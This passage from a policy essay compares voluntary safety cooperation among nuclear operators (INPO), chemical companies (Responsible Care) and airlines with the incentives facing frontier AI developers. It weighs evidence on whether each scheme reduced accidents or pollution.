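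OpenAI's pause is only one case, but it disproves the claim that no frontier developer will slow down unless its rivals do. It can't show how often developers would slow down alone, or how much longer OpenAI would have paused without competitors.

A later change in the legal position would be more informative. If regulators published clear guidance and the developers then agreed on a limit, fear of lawsuits had probably been holding them back. If the developers were allowed to agree on a limit and still didn't, the more likely cause would be commercial incentives or disagreement about the danger.

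## Evidence from other dangerous industries

Rival companies in nuclear power, chemicals and aviation have shared safety knowledge for decades, long enough for researchers to measure some of the results. American nuclear operators inspect each other strictly, and their reactors have become much more reliable. Chemical companies that joined a voluntary programme reduced their pollution no faster than companies that stayed out. These cases suggest what makes cooperation between rivals work, but three industries are too few for a proper test, and accident rates can fall for reasons other than sharing.

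### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had made the same mistake. They corrected it in time, but nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

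Later in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects incident reports and sends the lessons to its 22 members, which include every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States. Teams of INPO staff and experts from other utilities also review each reactor about every two years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Ho Nieh, who chairs the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", as Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026).

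INPO keeps its reports confidential, but at a closed session each year it shows the utilities' chief executives how their plants rank against each other, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. A bad review can also cost a utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. The insurer covers only INPO members, as Trout explains.

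When embarrassment and higher premiums don't work, INPO can turn to the regulator. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that INPO had twice shown the NRC its private assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Trout recounts an episode in which INPO gave the NRC damaging information about a plant's owner, and the owner's two top executives lost their jobs as a result.

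In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees explains why competitors would accept such an intrusive system. Another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every reactor, so each operator was hostage to the others' mistakes. This shared hazard gave the best operators a selfish reason to improve the worst. It also gave operators a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damning details about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

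### Did INPO make reactors safer?

The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, but such accidents are so rare that researchers also look at more common problems. Camacho describes a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. According to the US Energy Information Administration, reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002.

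INPO can't take credit for all of that improvement. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, and operators replaced equipment and retrained staff. From the late 1990s, utilities sold many reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked deregulation and mergers to a 10% rise in operating performance. Every American operator belongs to INPO, so researchers have no American non-members to compare them with.

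INPO's early members also had little reason to compete. Most sold electricity at regulated prices to customers who couldn't choose another supplier, so a utility lost no business by helping another run its plant well. Later competition didn't necessarily ruin this arrangement. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) found that safety improved at reactors after utilities sold them and price regulation ended. But the new owners were competing to run existing reactors cheaply under the same regulator, rather than to be the first to build a more powerful kind.

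A good safety record can also weaken the regulator that helped produce it. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of leaving the industry to regulate itself. In 2026, Nieh justified a plan to inspect plants less often by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO's influence depends partly on the threat of government action, fewer inspections could make its advice easier to ignore.

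### Chemical companies without sanctions

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for people who lived near a plant, the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so the companies, like the nuclear operators, had a shared reputation to protect.

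Their American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association didn't require outside checks. When King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason for this leniency was competition law, which limits the penalties competitors can impose on each other.

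King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, then calculated how far each plant's emissions were above or below what they would expect for its size and type of product.

Companies that joined were dirtier than average for their part of the industry, and from 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly difference was small, about a ninth of the usual variation in companies' annual improvement, and it was not statistically significant after King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. They found no sign that the programme reduced members' pollution, and only weak evidence that it made their relative performance worse.

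The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, but that trend alone doesn't show that the programme worked. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 points among members. The programme may still have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

Later work on pollution was also unfavourable to the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of companies that chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

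### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution didn't

The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members, but companies with more dangerous plants may have been more likely to join. To separate the programme's effect from this difference, they needed something that affected a company's decision to join but did not otherwise affect its accidents.

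Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership in the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. They used air pollution rules to make this estimate, because a company that already had to cut certain pollutants by law could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost and so had more reason to join.

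That figure is probably too high. It implies that without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents per plant as non-members had. It is also statistically significant only by a lenient standard. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead compared members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, a reduction of a little under a third.

A presentation of the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, explains the contrast with pollution. An accident costs the company itself money, and managers can prevent many accidents by giving safety more attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law didn't restrict several of the pollutants. On this account, the programme worked where it helped companies do what was already in their interest.

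From 2005, the association required outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. They also found no benefit from membership between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up. But they cite research showing that, after certification began, members reduced pollution more than non-members did. Outside checks may therefore matter most for safety measures that a company would rather not pay for.

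The programme did seem to protect reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one chemical company's accidents did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its programme. But because companies suffered less from each other's accidents, they also had less reason to police careless members.

### Airlines and protected reports

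In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power to punish them and removes their names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A pilot who makes an honest mistake is therefore usually better off reporting it than hiding it.

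Airlines also pool data from flight recorders, which can reveal a dangerous pattern before anyone reports it. For example, if several airlines' planes often approach the same runway too steeply, the cause is probably the approach procedure rather than one airline's training. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) attributes the safety of flying to this use of data, to cooperation between industry, workers and government, and to a decision not to compete on safety.

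In *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. But the risk at least roughly halved in nearly every decade, with no sudden improvement when data sharing began. Better engines, simulators and terrain-warning systems also arrived over the same years. Shared reports probably helped airlines and regulators decide what to fix, but we can't tell from the trend how many lives this saved.

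Data also don't prevent accidents unless the responsible body acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators later counted 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in a little over three years before the collision. The FAA could have found this pattern beforehand.

Those investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA and can therefore criticise it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that the board investigates accidents but can't make rules, and that the FAA issues any new ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that when companies, regulators and investigators aren't separate, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

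Airlines compete hard on fares and routes, but they don't develop new aircraft. Aircraft makers do, which makes them more like AI developers, and their record is less reassuring. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to keep up with a new Airbus model, and it left one of the plane's flight-control systems out of pilots' manuals. In 2018 and 2019, that system forced down the noses of two planes, and the crashes killed 346 people. Aviation's reporting systems and powerful regulator didn't prevent these decisions by Boeing.

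### Which conditions AI developers meet

The table gives a rough judgement of four conditions that could explain where cooperation worked.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Airlines | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident harms the others | Strongly | Yes, but less after the programme began | Yes | Probably, for a catastrophe |
| A regulator can punish carelessness | Yes | For accidents more than for pollution | Yes | Only in part |
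| Little competition on speed | Yes | Mostly | Yes, unlike aircraft makers | No |
| Frequent small accidents to learn from | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but they may teach less |

Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum could be the beginning of an equivalent to INPO, but that it has a very long way to go. AI developers share the risk of a catastrophe, but not of ordinary failures, because customers can compare how often each developer's models make mistakes. Even the Hugging Face breach doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. A few weeks later, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion, up from $47 billion in May, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. But the breach injured nobody, so it is weak evidence of how customers would react to a disaster.

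Companies with a shared interest in safety may also fail to cooperate until after a disaster. Trout points out that from 1975, American law made all reactor operators help pay for a major accident at any one plant. Even so, they didn't create an effective way to police each other until after the accident at Three Mile Island. AI developers have begun cooperating earlier, but their voluntary accord commits them to much less than INPO requires of its members.

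Even well-intentioned developers need to check one another's decisions. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse," in which the chance that someone mistakenly releases an unsafe system grows as more developers judge for themselves whether it is safe. An INPO-style review could help by having experts from other companies examine the decision.

INPO could threaten to report a careless operator to the NRC, but an auditor under the White House accord has no comparable American regulator to call. The United States has no standing agency that licenses frontier AI, although the government has delayed particular models. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. David Sacks argues that a licensing agency, which he calls a "DMV for AI" after the offices that license American drivers, would create long queues and help China. Kahn replies that restaurants and carmakers still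 compete under safety rules. King and Lenox suggest that independent certifiers, campaign groups or the press could supply some of the pressure if they can find out what a company is doing, but AI developers' secrecy makes that difficult.

AI developers have many small failures to study. Similar failures can occur at two companies, as with the website break-ins described earlier and the stuck valves at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposes a confidential database where AI professionals could raise concerns. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal for developers to decide in advance which events they must report, which would make it harder for them to explain away an embarrassing one later. *Beyond Training* adds, following the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, that reporting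 should be separate from liability.

These proposals would help developers learn from common failures, but the lessons may become outdated sooner than in older industries. A faulty valve behaves much the same way in similar reactors for decades, while a new AI model may be able to do harm that its predecessors couldn't. In that case, a long record of minor incidents would be little help in predicting the next model's worst risks.

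*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in AI safety. The main reason to expect less from them in AI than in those industries is that AI developers compete on speed. An AI developer that explains a dangerous capability may help a rival catch up, whereas a nuclear utility could explain how to prevent a valve failure without giving away anything it sold.

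Startups working to tight deadlines may soon test the nuclear industry's system of self-regulation. The US Department of Energy set a goal for new reactors in a pilot programme to sustain fission by July 4, 2026. In April, Camacho found that only one of the nine participating companies had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework, which developed around large conventional plants. Many startups are still years from producing electricity, and more may join when they need insurance, because insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor.
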